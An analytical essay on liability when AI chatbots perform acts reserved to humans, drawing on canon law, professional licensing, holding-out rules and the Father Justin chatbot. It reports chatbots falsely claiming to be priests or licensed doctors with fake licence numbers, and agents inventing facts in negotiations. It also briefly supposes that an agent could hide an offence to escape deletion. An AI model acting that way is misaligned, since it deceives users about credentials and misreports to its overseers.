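# Who is at fault when AI performs acts reserved to humans: canon law, professional licensing, unauthorized practice and impersonation rules

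## What it means to reserve an act to humans

A reserved act is one that a legal, professional or religious code allows, or gives effect to, only when a qualified human performs it. For example, only a priest can absolve a Catholic of sins, and in most American states only a licensed lawyer may tell someone else how the law applies to their situation. Most of these codes long predate software that can hold a conversation. AI systems now perform many reserved acts, or seem to, and it is often unclear whether such an act is valid, whether it broke a rule, and who is responsible for it: the company that deployed the system, a supervising professional, the user or nobody.

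Suppose a man uses the same chatbot three times in a week. On Monday he types out his sins, and the chatbot replies with a priest's words of absolution. On Wednesday it drafts a motion (a written request to a judge) to reopen a lawsuit he settled last year, and he files it. On Friday he lists some symptoms and asks whether he is talking to a real doctor. The chatbot says yes and gives a licence number.

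Chatbots have already been presented as priests and accused of acting as lawyers and doctors. The American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot priest called "Father Justin" in 2024. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI over court papers that the insurer alleges ChatGPT wrote. Pennsylvania went to court in May 2026 over a Character.AI chatbot that claimed to have a state medical licence. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. The roles can also blur within one conversation. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegations that ChatGPT mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance,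 and that he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

### Three kinds of reservation

A validity rule decides whether an act has any effect. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, which governs the Latin (Western) Catholic Church, only a priest can be the minister of penance, the sacrament in which Catholics confess and receive forgiveness. The priest also needs a "faculty", a permission to hear confessions that comes with certain offices or from a bishop or religious superior. If the speaker is not a priest, the act is invalid and nobody is absolved. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this sort of failure a misfire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a person who declares a new name for an ocean liner without any authority to name it, so the ship keeps its old name. Ordination works in the same way. So, generally, does an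 oath, which counts only if someone with the power to administer it does so.

A rule of this kind does not depend on skill. A priest without the faculty to hear confessions can validly absolve a person in danger of death, but a priest in good standing cannot validly absolve his own partner in a sexual sin unless that partner is in danger of death. A chatbot could not absolve anyone even if it gave wiser counsel than any confessor.

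A practice rule governs acts that anyone could physically do. An unlicensed person can draft a contract or set a bone, but the code forbids it as unauthorized practice. In the United States, each state decides which legal work is reserved to lawyers. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule: anybody may give out general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Drafting court pleadings for someone else is also reserved to lawyers. Because such a rule forbids the act without making it impossible, the man's motion exists, and a clerk may well stamp it, whatever a court later concludes about the chatbot's part in it.

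England and Wales reserve much less. The Legal Services Board's *Reserved legal activities* lists only six activities, including appearing in court, conducting litigation and administering oaths. Ordinary legal advice is not one of them. A chatbot's answer about an eviction could be unauthorized practice in most American states, but anyone in London may generally give the same answer.

A title rule restricts only the use of a name, so where a country protects only a profession's title, anyone may do the work under another name. Section 181 of the *Legal Services Act 2007*, the statute that contains the English list of reserved activities, makes it an offence for an unqualified person to pretend to be a barrister, even if they carry out none of those activities. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958*, on the regulation of professions, also treats "reserved activities" and a "protected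 professional title" as separate forms of regulation.

Misusing a title is one form of holding out, which means presenting oneself to the public as qualified, whether or not any service follows. Some statutes prohibit holding out as well as unlicensed practice. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the state's Medical Practice Act, which separately prohibits practising medicine without a licence, purporting to practise it, claiming authority through a title such as "physician", and claiming that authority in any other way. Friday's reply could fall under the last two prohibitions even if the chatbot never offered a diagnosis.

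The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished laws that impose duties from laws that confer powers, such as the power to make a will or pass a statute. This distinction helps explain why a failed absolution and an unlicensed operation seem so different. Someone who makes a will incorrectly breaches no duty and commits no offence, but the will is void. Kramer (2023), in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, accepts the distinction but thinks Hart overstated it, because making an act void sometimes works much like a punishment. For example, the law refuses to enforce contracts with people below a certain age partly to deter others from exploiting them.

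The kinds also overlap in practice. In *Robb v. Smith*, an Illinois case of 1841 that Kalish recounts, the state's supreme court held a brief invalid because a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed it. The breach of a practice rule thus also deprived the act of its effect. Canon law is narrower, since under canon 10 a law makes an act null only if it expressly provides for nullity. It is therefore never safe to infer that an act was void because it was illegal, or the reverse.

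### Why codes reserve acts

The most obvious reason to reserve an act is to ensure competence. A client usually knows far less than the professional and cannot judge the work, so the rules protect the public by requiring professionals to be tested in advance. Lawyers sit bar exams, and a priest receives the faculty to hear confessions only if an examination or other evidence shows that he is suitable. In 1841 the Illinois court described the licensing rule as shielding the client "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Some of those mistakes, such as a missed deadline in a deportation case, are permanent.

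An authority can also take a licence away, just as a bishop can revoke a confessor's faculty for a grave cause. Escher and colleagues note that licensed lawyers owe duties of competence, loyalty and confidentiality, that privilege protects their conversations with clients, and that a disciplinary system can suspend them or order restitution. None of this applies when a nonlawyer does the work, and a chatbot would have no licence to revoke even if it passed every bar exam.

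Penance adds a reason for reserving an act to humans that has little to do with how well the act is performed. Under canon 978 the confessor is "equally a judge and a physician", and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* calls the priest "the sign and the instrument of God's merciful love for the sinner". On this view a human minister is part of the act itself, so no evidence about how well a machine performs could count against the reservation.

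The least flattering reason to reserve an act is that doing so keeps competitors out. Escher and colleagues cite empirical work in which lawyers filed the complaints that start enforcement more often than consumers did, and most enforcement officials reported few cases of serious consumer injury in a year. This is evidence of self-interest, but weaker evidence that unlicensed advice is harmless, because some injured clients, such as those who have been deported, are unlikely to complain to a bar committee. The European Union takes the worry about self-interest seriously. It rules out purely economic grounds for restricting a profession, and its directive contains a warning that professional bodies may favour established operators over new entrants.

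The competence argument weakens as AI improves, but the arguments from accountability and meaning do not. EU member states must consider whether technology has narrowed or widened the knowledge gap between professionals and consumers. Where only the consumer is at risk, they must also consider whether a lighter measure, such as protecting the professional title, would be enough. Some American legislatures have instead banned AI therapy chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans apply to software explicitly, whereas older licensing laws list the humans who may perform an act and leave open what follows for software.

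### The parties

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts a system into public use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A clinic that runs a chatbot on another organisation's model is only a deployer.

A supervising professional is a licensed human who oversees the system's work and is accountable for it, and none of the man's three conversations had one. Medicine relies heavily on such supervision. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes frameworks around the world that require a licensed professional to remain accountable for safety-critical decisions about patients at all times.

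The user types the prompts and sometimes also helps create the character that answers. Character.AI users write characters for other users to talk to, and have created more than eighteen million. In White's investigation, the reporter sometimes had to enter a description before a site would generate a doctor. An injured third party is someone outside the conversation who is harmed by it, as the insurer in *Nippon Life* says it was when it had to answer the filings. The AI system produced the words. OpenAI's position in that case is that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and so cannot practise law.

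### Fault, liability, sanction and remedy

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things. Fault is blame for doing wrong on purpose or through carelessness. Liability is a legal duty to answer for an outcome, usually by paying or submitting to a penalty. It often follows fault, but strict liability does not depend on intent or carelessness, and vicarious liability makes one party, such as an employer, answer for the wrong of another who acts for it. A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes on a wrongdoer, such as a fine, a prison term, the loss of a licence or excommunication. A remedy repairs the harm or stops the wrong, for example through money or an injunction (a court order to stop). The natural remedy for an invalid act is to do it again properly, as when a penitent who confessed to a chatbot then confesses to a priest.

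A person can be entitled to compensation even when nobody is to blame or deserves a sanction. For example, a tenants' charity puts a chatbot on its website. Its lawyers test the system thoroughly and review its answers every week, but a bug that no reasonable test would have found gives one tenant the wrong court date, and she loses a $2,000 deposit. Nobody was careless, but if the law imposes strict liability, the charity must still pay her $2,000.

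Suppose the website belongs to a man who sells legal advice from a chatbot, knows that it invents court dates, and leaves it running. The tenant loses the same $2,000. The man is plainly at fault, and the state fines him, but the fine goes to the treasury and the tenant may get nothing. Escher and colleagues point out that a nonlawyer is generally not liable for legal malpractice, because no lawyer-client relationship existed to create the duty. To recover her loss, she would need some other legal claim, and he would need enough money to pay it.

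Lawmakers choose how closely to tie remedy to fault. Canon 128 of the Vatican's Code of Canon Law requires anyone who illegitimately causes damage through malice or negligence to repair it. Under that rule, the charity would owe its tenant nothing because it was careful.

### Five questions for any case

With these distinctions in hand, any case of an AI system and a reserved act comes down to five questions.

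1. Did the act take effect? The absolution did not. The motion is a real court filing unless a judge strikes it. A false claim to be a doctor has no legal effect to lose.

2. Did the act break a rule? The answer is independent of the previous one. An absolution that absolves nobody may still be an offence, since canon law punishes simulation of a sacrament, which means pretending to administer it.

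3. Who broke it? The man himself probably did nothing wrong by filing his own motion, because unauthorized practice statutes exempt people who represent themselves. A friend who drafted it for him would have no such exemption. Nor must the offender be the one who did the work. Under section 16 of the *Legal Services Act 2007*, as it stood in April 2022, an employer who is entitled to carry on a reserved activity still commits an offence by carrying it on through an employee who is not.

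4. With what state of mind? English law gives a defence to a person who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, of the offence, as Russell-Cooke's *What's reserved* explains. The Vatican's penal canons exempt an offender who lacked the use of reason. The answer depends heavily on which party is under discussion. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot have knowledge or intent, and the insurer replies that the intent that matters is OpenAI's own.

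5. Who can enforce the rule? Pennsylvania's medical board can ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt. Private people usually have to show their own loss, as the parents in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* are trying to do; they allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine when it designed a schedule for tapering off their daughter's anti-seizure drug. A bishop has a shorter reach than either. Merely ecclesiastical laws bind only Catholics, so a church penalty means little to a software company.

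## Whether an AI system can be the offender

Many licensing rules begin "no person shall" or "whoever", so who can break them depends on who counts as a person. The Dictionary Act, which sets default meanings for American federal statutes, defines both "person" and "whoever" to include corporations, companies and partnerships as well as individuals. *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) has a similar definition of "person" for that state's code, covering corporations, firms, companies and associations, but it expressly excludes AI and software.

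The federal definition of "person" doesn't mention software. That doesn't strictly exclude it, because a definition that "includes" some things may leave room for others. But everything the definition lists can own property, be sued and pay a fine, and a chatbot can do none of these. Some statutes use narrower words. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a Stanford white paper on AI and legal intent, points out that lawyers typically take "individual" and "natural person" to mean a human being, so a rule that begins "no individual shall" might not apply even to a company.

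Companies can be offenders. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railroad whose staff had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railroad had no mind of its own, so the court attributed its employees' acts and intentions to it.

### The argument from "person"

People who argue that nobody is at fault for a chatbot's act usually reason that only a person can break a rule that begins "no person shall", and a chatbot is not a person. On this view, either some other person broke the rule or nobody did.

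Somebody else can have done the forbidden thing even though a chatbot produced the words. It is trivially true that either somebody broke a rule or nobody did, but the chatbot's involvement doesn't settle which. When a vending machine in a hotel lobby sells cigarettes to a child, its operator has made an illegal sale, although no seller was in the room. Contract law already works this way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form contracts that no human reviews. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the system supplies the intent that a contract needs.

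Holding out as a professional is harder to attribute to someone than selling cigarettes. A person who puts up a brass plate reading "Doctor" has clearly claimed to be a doctor, because that person chose the word. Often nobody chose the chatbot's words. The company picked a model, wrote some instructions and opened the service to the public, and the chatbot gave a false licence number. So the suggestion that nobody broke the rule is persuasive mainly because no human meant this to happen, and the definition of "person" adds very little.

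Gervais and Nay note that the laws of several American states allow an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company sold legal advice, the company itself could be charged, since it is a legal person. But there might be no human who knew what it was doing, and the company might have no money.

### Courts on human inventors and authors

Courts have had to decide whether a machine can fill a human role in intellectual property law mostly because Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The US Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", and in 2022 the federal appeals court for patents held that this means a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in December 2023. An Australian judge had agreed with him in 2021, reasoning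 that "inventor", like "computer" or "dishwasher", can name either a person or a thing, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2022.

In his copyright case, Thaler applied in 2019 to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. He listed another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner of the copyright. The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. According to Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the court held that a work an autonomous AI system creates entirely by itself cannot have copyright. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the court relied on the rest of the statute, in which copyright lasts for a term tied to the author's life and passes to the author's heirs. On March 2, 2026 the Supreme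 Court declined to hear the case. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices remain free to consider the human authorship requirement in a later case.

Licensing law can be read the same way. A statute that requires applicants to have a medical degree, pass an examination and be of good character is plainly about humans, so a chatbot can't hold the licence. But the prohibition on practising without one isn't necessarily limited to humans, because "no person shall" normally covers companies too.

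The Thaler cases also give little support to the idea that a machine's act is nobody's act. Late in the case, Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he had given up the argument earlier. The picture had no author in law partly because the only human candidate had disclaimed the role on the form. A company accused of unauthorized practice would have reason to make the same claim, that the machine acted and the company merely owned it. In copyright, this harms only the claimant, who loses his own right, but in a licensing case it would harm the patient or client, and there is no good reason to let the company choose who counts as the actor.

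### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have settled the question of AI's legal status by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or enacted legislation denying that AI can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

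Tennessee followed in April 2026. Legilist's *SB 837* records that the bill originally defined "human being", "life" and "natural person", but a Senate amendment reduced it to a single provision that "person" in the Tennessee code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. The announcement by Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions robots that companies have appointed as chief executives, and licensing was not among the sponsors' concerns.

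Other attempts to deny AI personhood have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the state ended up with almost no new AI regulation. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, had told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would" (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*).

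The comparison with a hammer is useful but limited. A hammer has no rights or duties, and if it breaks a window, we look for whoever swung it. Putting software in the same legal class as hammers doesn't establish who is responsible for what the software does. Tennessee's definition settles the second step of the argument above, that the chatbot is not a person, throughout the state's code, but the company can still argue that it didn't practise medicine either.

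A legislature needs a second rule to assign responsibility, and Tennessee wrote one for a single profession in the same session. According to LexBlog (2026), SB 1580 forbids "a person who develops or deploys" an AI system to advertise or represent that the system can act as a qualified mental health professional. The rule covers the developer's or deployer's own conduct, so it applies whether or not the chatbot was practising a profession.

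Proposals in Ohio and Kentucky each combine a bar on AI personhood with a rule against blaming the AI. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), its sponsor wants people, businesses or developers to be held accountable, so that blaming the AI is no longer a defence. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a state representative is proposing a law under which AI could not be a person or a shield from criminal liability. The rule against using AI as a shield would do more for an injured patient than the rule on personhood.

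The Regulatory Review's article objects that these laws are premature and too categorical, and that each one closes the question permanently while research on AI cognition continues. "Permanently" seems too strong, since any later legislature can amend a definition. A state could also decide who should pay when a chatbot gives somebody the wrong dose without deciding whether chatbots might one day have interests worth protecting.

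### Guilty minds and innocent agents

Most serious crimes require a state of mind as well as an act. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four such states of mind. A person acts purposely when they aim at the result, and knowingly when they are aware of what they are doing or practically certain of what will follow. They act recklessly when they consciously ignore a serious and unjustified risk, and negligently when they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

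What a defendant believed matters a good deal for guilt. In 1952 the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Joseph Morissette, a scrap collector who had taken old bomb casings from an Air Force range. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, and the trial judge had not let the jury consider that.

A company's fault for its chatbot's false claims doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a person. Suppose a company's health chatbot tells a patient that it holds a state medical licence. The company acted with purpose if it wrote that claim into the chatbot's instructions, and with knowledge if it left the claim in place after users complained. Its engineers were reckless if they knew that medical chatbots tend to falsely claim to be licensed and launched this one without checking, and negligent if they didn't know but should have. If the company had tested for such claims and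 found none before this one, no human had a guilty mind, and only a strict liability rule could make the company liable.

Criminal law dealt with a similar problem long before computers. In an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old gave the baby a fatal dose. The child was too young to be guilty of a crime, and the court treated the mother as the murderer, as if she had given the dose herself. Under this doctrine, called innocent agency, a person who acts through a child or a deceived adult is the principal offender rather than an accomplice, because the one who physically did the act committed no crime to be an accomplice to.

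This extends easily to software. Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal law scholar, made the extension in a 2010 article, and Gervais and Nay accept it for simpler systems that somebody uses as an instrument of crime. Strictly speaking, a chatbot is not a person as a child is, so it may be closer to the bottle than to the five-year-old, but the mother is guilty in either case.

The doctrine also limits OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT cannot have intent, because an instrument's innocence doesn't show that the person behind it is innocent. The five-year-old had no intent to kill either, and canon law likewise exempts those who lack the use of reason. Innocent agency attributes the act to whoever set it in motion, but only if that person has a guilty mind. It would cover the company that told Dr. Ames to lie and probably the one that ignored the complaints, but not the one that tested carefully.

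On the same reasoning, a licensed doctor who uses software to draft a diagnosis and adopts it as her own hasn't committed unlicensed practice, because she is the one practising and she has a licence.

### Does persistence amount to intent?

Gervais and Nay think the search for a human mind behind each act misses how the law uses intent. Courts can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer intent from conduct, and sometimes they impute it outright, as they do with companies. They consider whether someone kept going when obstacles appeared and changed methods to get around them. A man who tries a locked door may be lost, but he probably isn't if he then tries the windows and comes back with a crowbar. Gervais and Nay argue that AI agents now persist and adapt in this way.

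In the first of two experiments, an AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system in a test environment deliberately sabotaged with missing software, blocked file permissions, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent never swapped its goal for an easier one, even when it gave up, and it almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. Oddly, it finished most often when all four kinds of sabotage were active, apparently because small fixes would not work and it had to start again with a different approach, such as another programming language.

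The second experiment put two agents on opposite sides of a software licensing negotiation 100 times. Every session ended in agreement. The agents also made up details, including budget ceilings and cost limits that were not in their instructions.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far it acts on its own initiative, whether it persists, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it is deployed. A system's conduct could count as intentional for a civil claim but not for a criminal one. Dr. Ames would fit these factors fairly well if it answered a patient's doubts with a licence number, and doubts about the number with the name of a medical school.

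The experiments are modest evidence, because sticking to a clearly stated coding task for fifty short trials falls short of forming a plan to deceive patients, and there was no human comparison group. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also designed the test set-up, ran it and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Still, the basic finding will not surprise anyone who has watched a coding agent work through a string of errors.

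A more serious objection is that persistence is only evidence of intent, and software may have no intent. Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely when the result is their "conscious object", which is roughly what they want. When a man returns with a crowbar, we infer that he wants to get in because we already know that people have wants. Whether software has wants is in dispute. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote, liken AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks of harm. Gervais and Nay concede that their first experiment doesn't show that the system "desired" the outcome.

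The law doesn't always require that a person wanted to cause harm. In a 1955 Washington case, a five-year-old moved a garden chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. The state's supreme court held that he could be liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, whether or not he wanted her hurt. A chatbot judged by this test would still have to know things in the relevant sense, and whether it does is also disputed.

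This dispute matters less for reserved acts than one might expect, because Gervais and Nay don't want to convict the software. They think it would be a mistake to attribute a guilty mind to it, and instead use its behaviour as evidence against the humans. Once a company knows that agents improvise around obstacles and invent facts to get a deal, it can't call the next invented fact unforeseeable. Releasing such a system into healthcare without safeguards starts to look reckless. If the company refuses to test because it would rather not find out, courts can apply wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. I find this the most useful part of the paper, and it would hold even if every claim about machine intent were false.

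### Punishing the system itself

Hallevy went beyond treating AI as an innocent agent and proposed that a system which meets both the outward and mental elements of a crime should itself be criminally liable, alongside any human. For AI systems, he suggested deletion in place of the death penalty and a period out of service in place of prison.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch conclude that the law should not punish AI systems, though they don't find the idea absurd. They argue that when a system causes a serious harm that would be a crime if a human had done it, and no human is to blame, a conviction might express public condemnation on the victim's behalf. Losing a valuable system might also make its owners more careful. Nor does a system's lack of a mind automatically rule out punishment, since the law already punishes companies. But punishing AI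 would require large changes to criminal law, perhaps including some form of legal personhood. Abbott and Sarch think that new negligence offences for people who design, test or operate AI badly, along with wider civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits.

They seem right about that. If a court orders the Dr. Ames character deleted, the company can launch a replacement called Dr. Bell the same day. If the court orders the underlying model deleted, the company bears the loss, which a fine could impose more simply. Gervais and Nay similarly argue that nobody can shame or deter the system, and that any financial loss falls on its developer or deployer. A sufficiently capable agent might respond to the threat of deletion, but it could do so by hiding the offence.

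The comparison with companies doesn't support treating an AI system as an offender either. When fining a company works, it works because shareholders lose money and managers worry about their jobs. Animals may be a closer comparison. Modern law puts the duty on the owner of a dangerous animal and doesn't consider whether the animal is guilty, although a French court had a pig hanged for killing a child in 1386.

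Some people want AI personhood for a more practical reason, to create a defendant who can pay. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but nothing came of it. An electronic person with compulsory insurance could compensate the patient whom Dr. Ames misled, but so could a company with compulsory insurance, without any new legal status. An electronic person without insurance would be worse than nothing, because the company could argue that the electronic person was the right one to sue, and the patient would win her case against a defendant with no assets.

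At a Vatican meeting on AI on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm to face "a faceless entity" (English wording from Marcus, *Report from the Vatican*, 2026). In the official Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he calls machines tools, not persons. The Pontifical Academy for Life sponsored the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with the risks of AI (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, 2026).

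Pope Leo gives two kinds of reason. The first is about the nature of machines, which he says have no body, feel no joy or pain, and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. The second is about what happens to victims, and someone who rejects his view of machines could still accept it. A large company is a faceless entity too, but a court can summon its directors and reach its money. Leo also asked for clear mechanisms of accountability and remedies for harm, and a statute that merely denies personhood to software provides neither.

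## Sacraments simulated by a machine in Catholic canon law

Absolution given by a chatbot is invalid, but a person who brought it about may still have committed an offence. That depends on what the person knew and intended, and the answer is often unclear because the drafters of the penal canons had human impostors in mind.

### Why the absolution has no effect

Canons 965 and 966 require anyone who absolves to be a priest and to have a faculty, which is a permission to absolve. If a priest's faculty has expired, his bishop can renew it by letter, but a letter cannot give a layman the ordination he lacks. A chatbot also lacks ordination and, unlike a layman, cannot receive it, because only a baptised man can be validly ordained.

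The Church does sometimes supply a missing permission. Suppose a retired priest fills in at a parish for the summer, and nobody notices that his faculty to hear confessions ran out in June. The parishioners reasonably assume that he can absolve them. Under canon 144, the Church supplies the faculty in cases of "common error" like this one, so his absolutions are valid even though he had no right to give them.

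Canon 144 can't validate a confession to a chatbot, even if the penitent honestly believes it is a priest. The canon supplies a faculty to a man who already has the power of a priest, and a chatbot is not such a man. This is true no matter how many users share the mistake or how reasonable it is.

The deceived penitent has done nothing wrong, and normally he just has to confess again to a priest. The Catechism teaches that perfect contrition, sorrow arising from love of God, obtains forgiveness even of mortal sins if the person firmly intends to go to confession as soon as possible. The mistake matters most for a dying person who doesn't send for a priest because he thinks he has already confessed.

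Baptism is a useful contrast because the Church places few limits on who can perform it. In an emergency anyone can baptise, even an atheist nurse, if she pours water, says the right words and intends to do what the Church does when it baptises. A machine that pours water and plays a recording of the words does not validly baptise, because it has no such intention, or none that Catholic theology would recognise. The case is harder if a nurse who cannot use her hands says the words herself while a robot arm she controls pours the water. She has the intention, but it is arguable whether the robot's pouring counts as her washing the child. A cautious priest would probably baptise the child conditionally, as the Code allows where there is real doubt about whether the first baptism was valid.

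A sacrament can be invalid without anyone being at fault. For years a priest in Phoenix, Arizona, said "We baptize you" instead of the rite's "I baptize you". The Vatican's doctrinal office ruled in 2020 that the plural makes a baptism invalid, and in 2022 the diocese had to tell thousands of people that they might need to be baptised again, though nobody suggested that the priest had meant any harm.

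### The offences

The current penal canons come from the Vatican's *New Book VI of the Code of Canon Law* (2021), Pope Francis's revision of the Code's rules on crimes and penalties. Canon 1379 §1 covers a person who can't validly absolve but "attempts to do so" or "hears a sacramental confession". The penalty is an interdict, which bars the offender from receiving the sacraments and taking an active part in worship, and a cleric also incurs suspension. Both penalties are automatic (*latae sententiae*), so the offender incurs them by committing the act, without a trial. Church authorities can add others, up to excommunication.

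Canon 1379 §5 is broader and milder. It applies to anyone who in some other way "pretends to administer a sacrament", and it leaves the choice of a "just penalty" to the judge or superior. Canon 1389 applies to anyone who "unlawfully exercises the office of a priest" in a way that the earlier canons do not cover. Canon 1386 §3 punishes anyone who uses a technical device to record what the priest or penitent says in a sacramental confession, "either real or simulated", or who spreads it through the media.

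The gravest of these offences, including attempted absolution, simulated absolution and the recording of confessions, are reserved to the Vatican's doctrinal office. A bishop would have to refer a serious complaint to Rome and couldn't simply try the case himself.

Under canon 1321, a violation can be punished only if it is "gravely imputable by reason of malice or of culpability". Malice means deliberate violation, and culpability means failure to take due care. The canon allows punishment for carelessness only where a law or precept (an order to a particular person) expressly provides for it. None of the three canons just described (1379, 1386 and 1389) does, so someone who carelessly brings about a false absolution commits no punishable offence under them.

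The 2021 text also added an explicit presumption of innocence, which is in slight tension with an older rule that presumes imputability once an external violation has occurred. The two are compatible if the accuser has to prove that the accused did the act, and the accused then has to show that he didn't do it on purpose. That burden on the accused makes sense for a man posing as a priest, but it is much less fair to a programmer whose software produced a sentence she had never seen.

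Canon 1322 treats people who habitually lack the use of reason as incapable of an offence. Canon 1323 exempts anyone under sixteen, anyone who without fault didn't know that they were violating a law, and anyone who violated one because of a chance event that they couldn't foresee or avoid. Under canon 1324, even a deliberate offender escapes the automatic penalties if, through no fault of their own, they didn't know that the law carried a penalty. This exception would cover most software engineers. But canon 1325 doesn't accept "crass or supine or affected" ignorance as an excuse, which means ignorance through gross neglect or by choice. Ignorance by choice resembles what secular courts call wilful blindness.

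Canon 1329 extends penalties to people who conspire with the principal offender, and to accomplices without whose help an offence with an automatic penalty wouldn't have happened. Under the milder canon 1339, a bishop can warn a person who is close to committing an offence, or whom he seriously suspects of one. He can also correct behaviour that causes "scandal", which in Catholic usage means leading others into error or sin.

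### Father Justin

In late April 2024, Catholic Answers, a lay-run group in California that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, an animated figure in clerical dress. Users soon reported that it claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi, heard their confessions and gave them absolution. It also told one user that Gatorade could be used to baptise a baby in an emergency, although the Code requires true water. Within days the group removed the collar and relaunched the character as a lay theologian called Justin. The group's president, Christopher Check, said it had chosen a priest to convey knowledge and authority and out of respect for the clergy.

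The software cannot be the offender. In canon law a human being becomes a person with rights and duties in the Church through baptism, which software cannot receive. Canon 1322 concerns human beings whose reason has failed, so it doesn't cover a chatbot, though applying it would lead to the same result.

If the chatbot isn't an offender, nobody can be its accomplice, since canon 1329 presupposes a principal. A human could be charged only with committing the offence through the software, much as English law treated the mother with the laudanum. The penal canons don't explicitly state such a doctrine, and deriving one by interpretation is risky because canon 18 requires a strict reading of laws that impose penalties.

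Canon 1379 §1 covers a person who "attempts" to absolve. On the natural reading, the people who built Father Justin did not do this, because they were trying to build a chatbot that answered questions about Catholicism. The case would change if one of them had instructed it to answer a confession with the words of absolution. Even then, it is arguable whether he attempted to absolve anyone himself. Arranging an imitation sounds more like the offense in canon 1379 §5.

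Whether that paragraph applies depends on what counts as pretending. An actor playing a priest in a film can speak the whole formula of absolution over another actor without committing an offence, because everybody understands that it's a performance. That defence doesn't cover Father Justin, which told users that it was real. The pretence was complete from the user's side, but no human at Catholic Answers seems to have intended it, so the charge again fails for lack of malice.

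The designers may still have been careless. Language models readily play whatever part a user gives them, and someone is likely to say "Bless me, Father" to a chatbot in a Roman collar. A few hours of testing would probably have shown the problem. But canon 1321 does not punish carelessness here. If the designers had seen a test conversation in which the character absolved someone, and launched it anyway, the violation would start to look deliberate. The rule that crass ignorance is no excuse helps an accuser less than it seems to, because it does not turn neglect into malice.

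The same goes for the group's managers. They had no apparent plan to simulate a sacrament, and they withdrew the character quickly once people complained. If they had left it running for a month, knowing that it was absolving people, a canonist could reasonably have called that deliberate. Before then, a bishop could more easily have corrected the managers under canon 1339 because of the scandal, without proving any offence, than prosecuted them. If they ignored him, he could have issued a precept ordering them to take the character down. Canon 1371 §1 punishes a person who persists in disobeying such an order after a warning, whether or not software can simulate a sacrament.

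Canon 1389, which punishes the unlawful exercise of a priest's office, adds little. Depicting a cartoon character in a clerical collar isn't an exercise of that office, and the acts that might be (hearing a confession, giving absolution) already fall under canon 1379.

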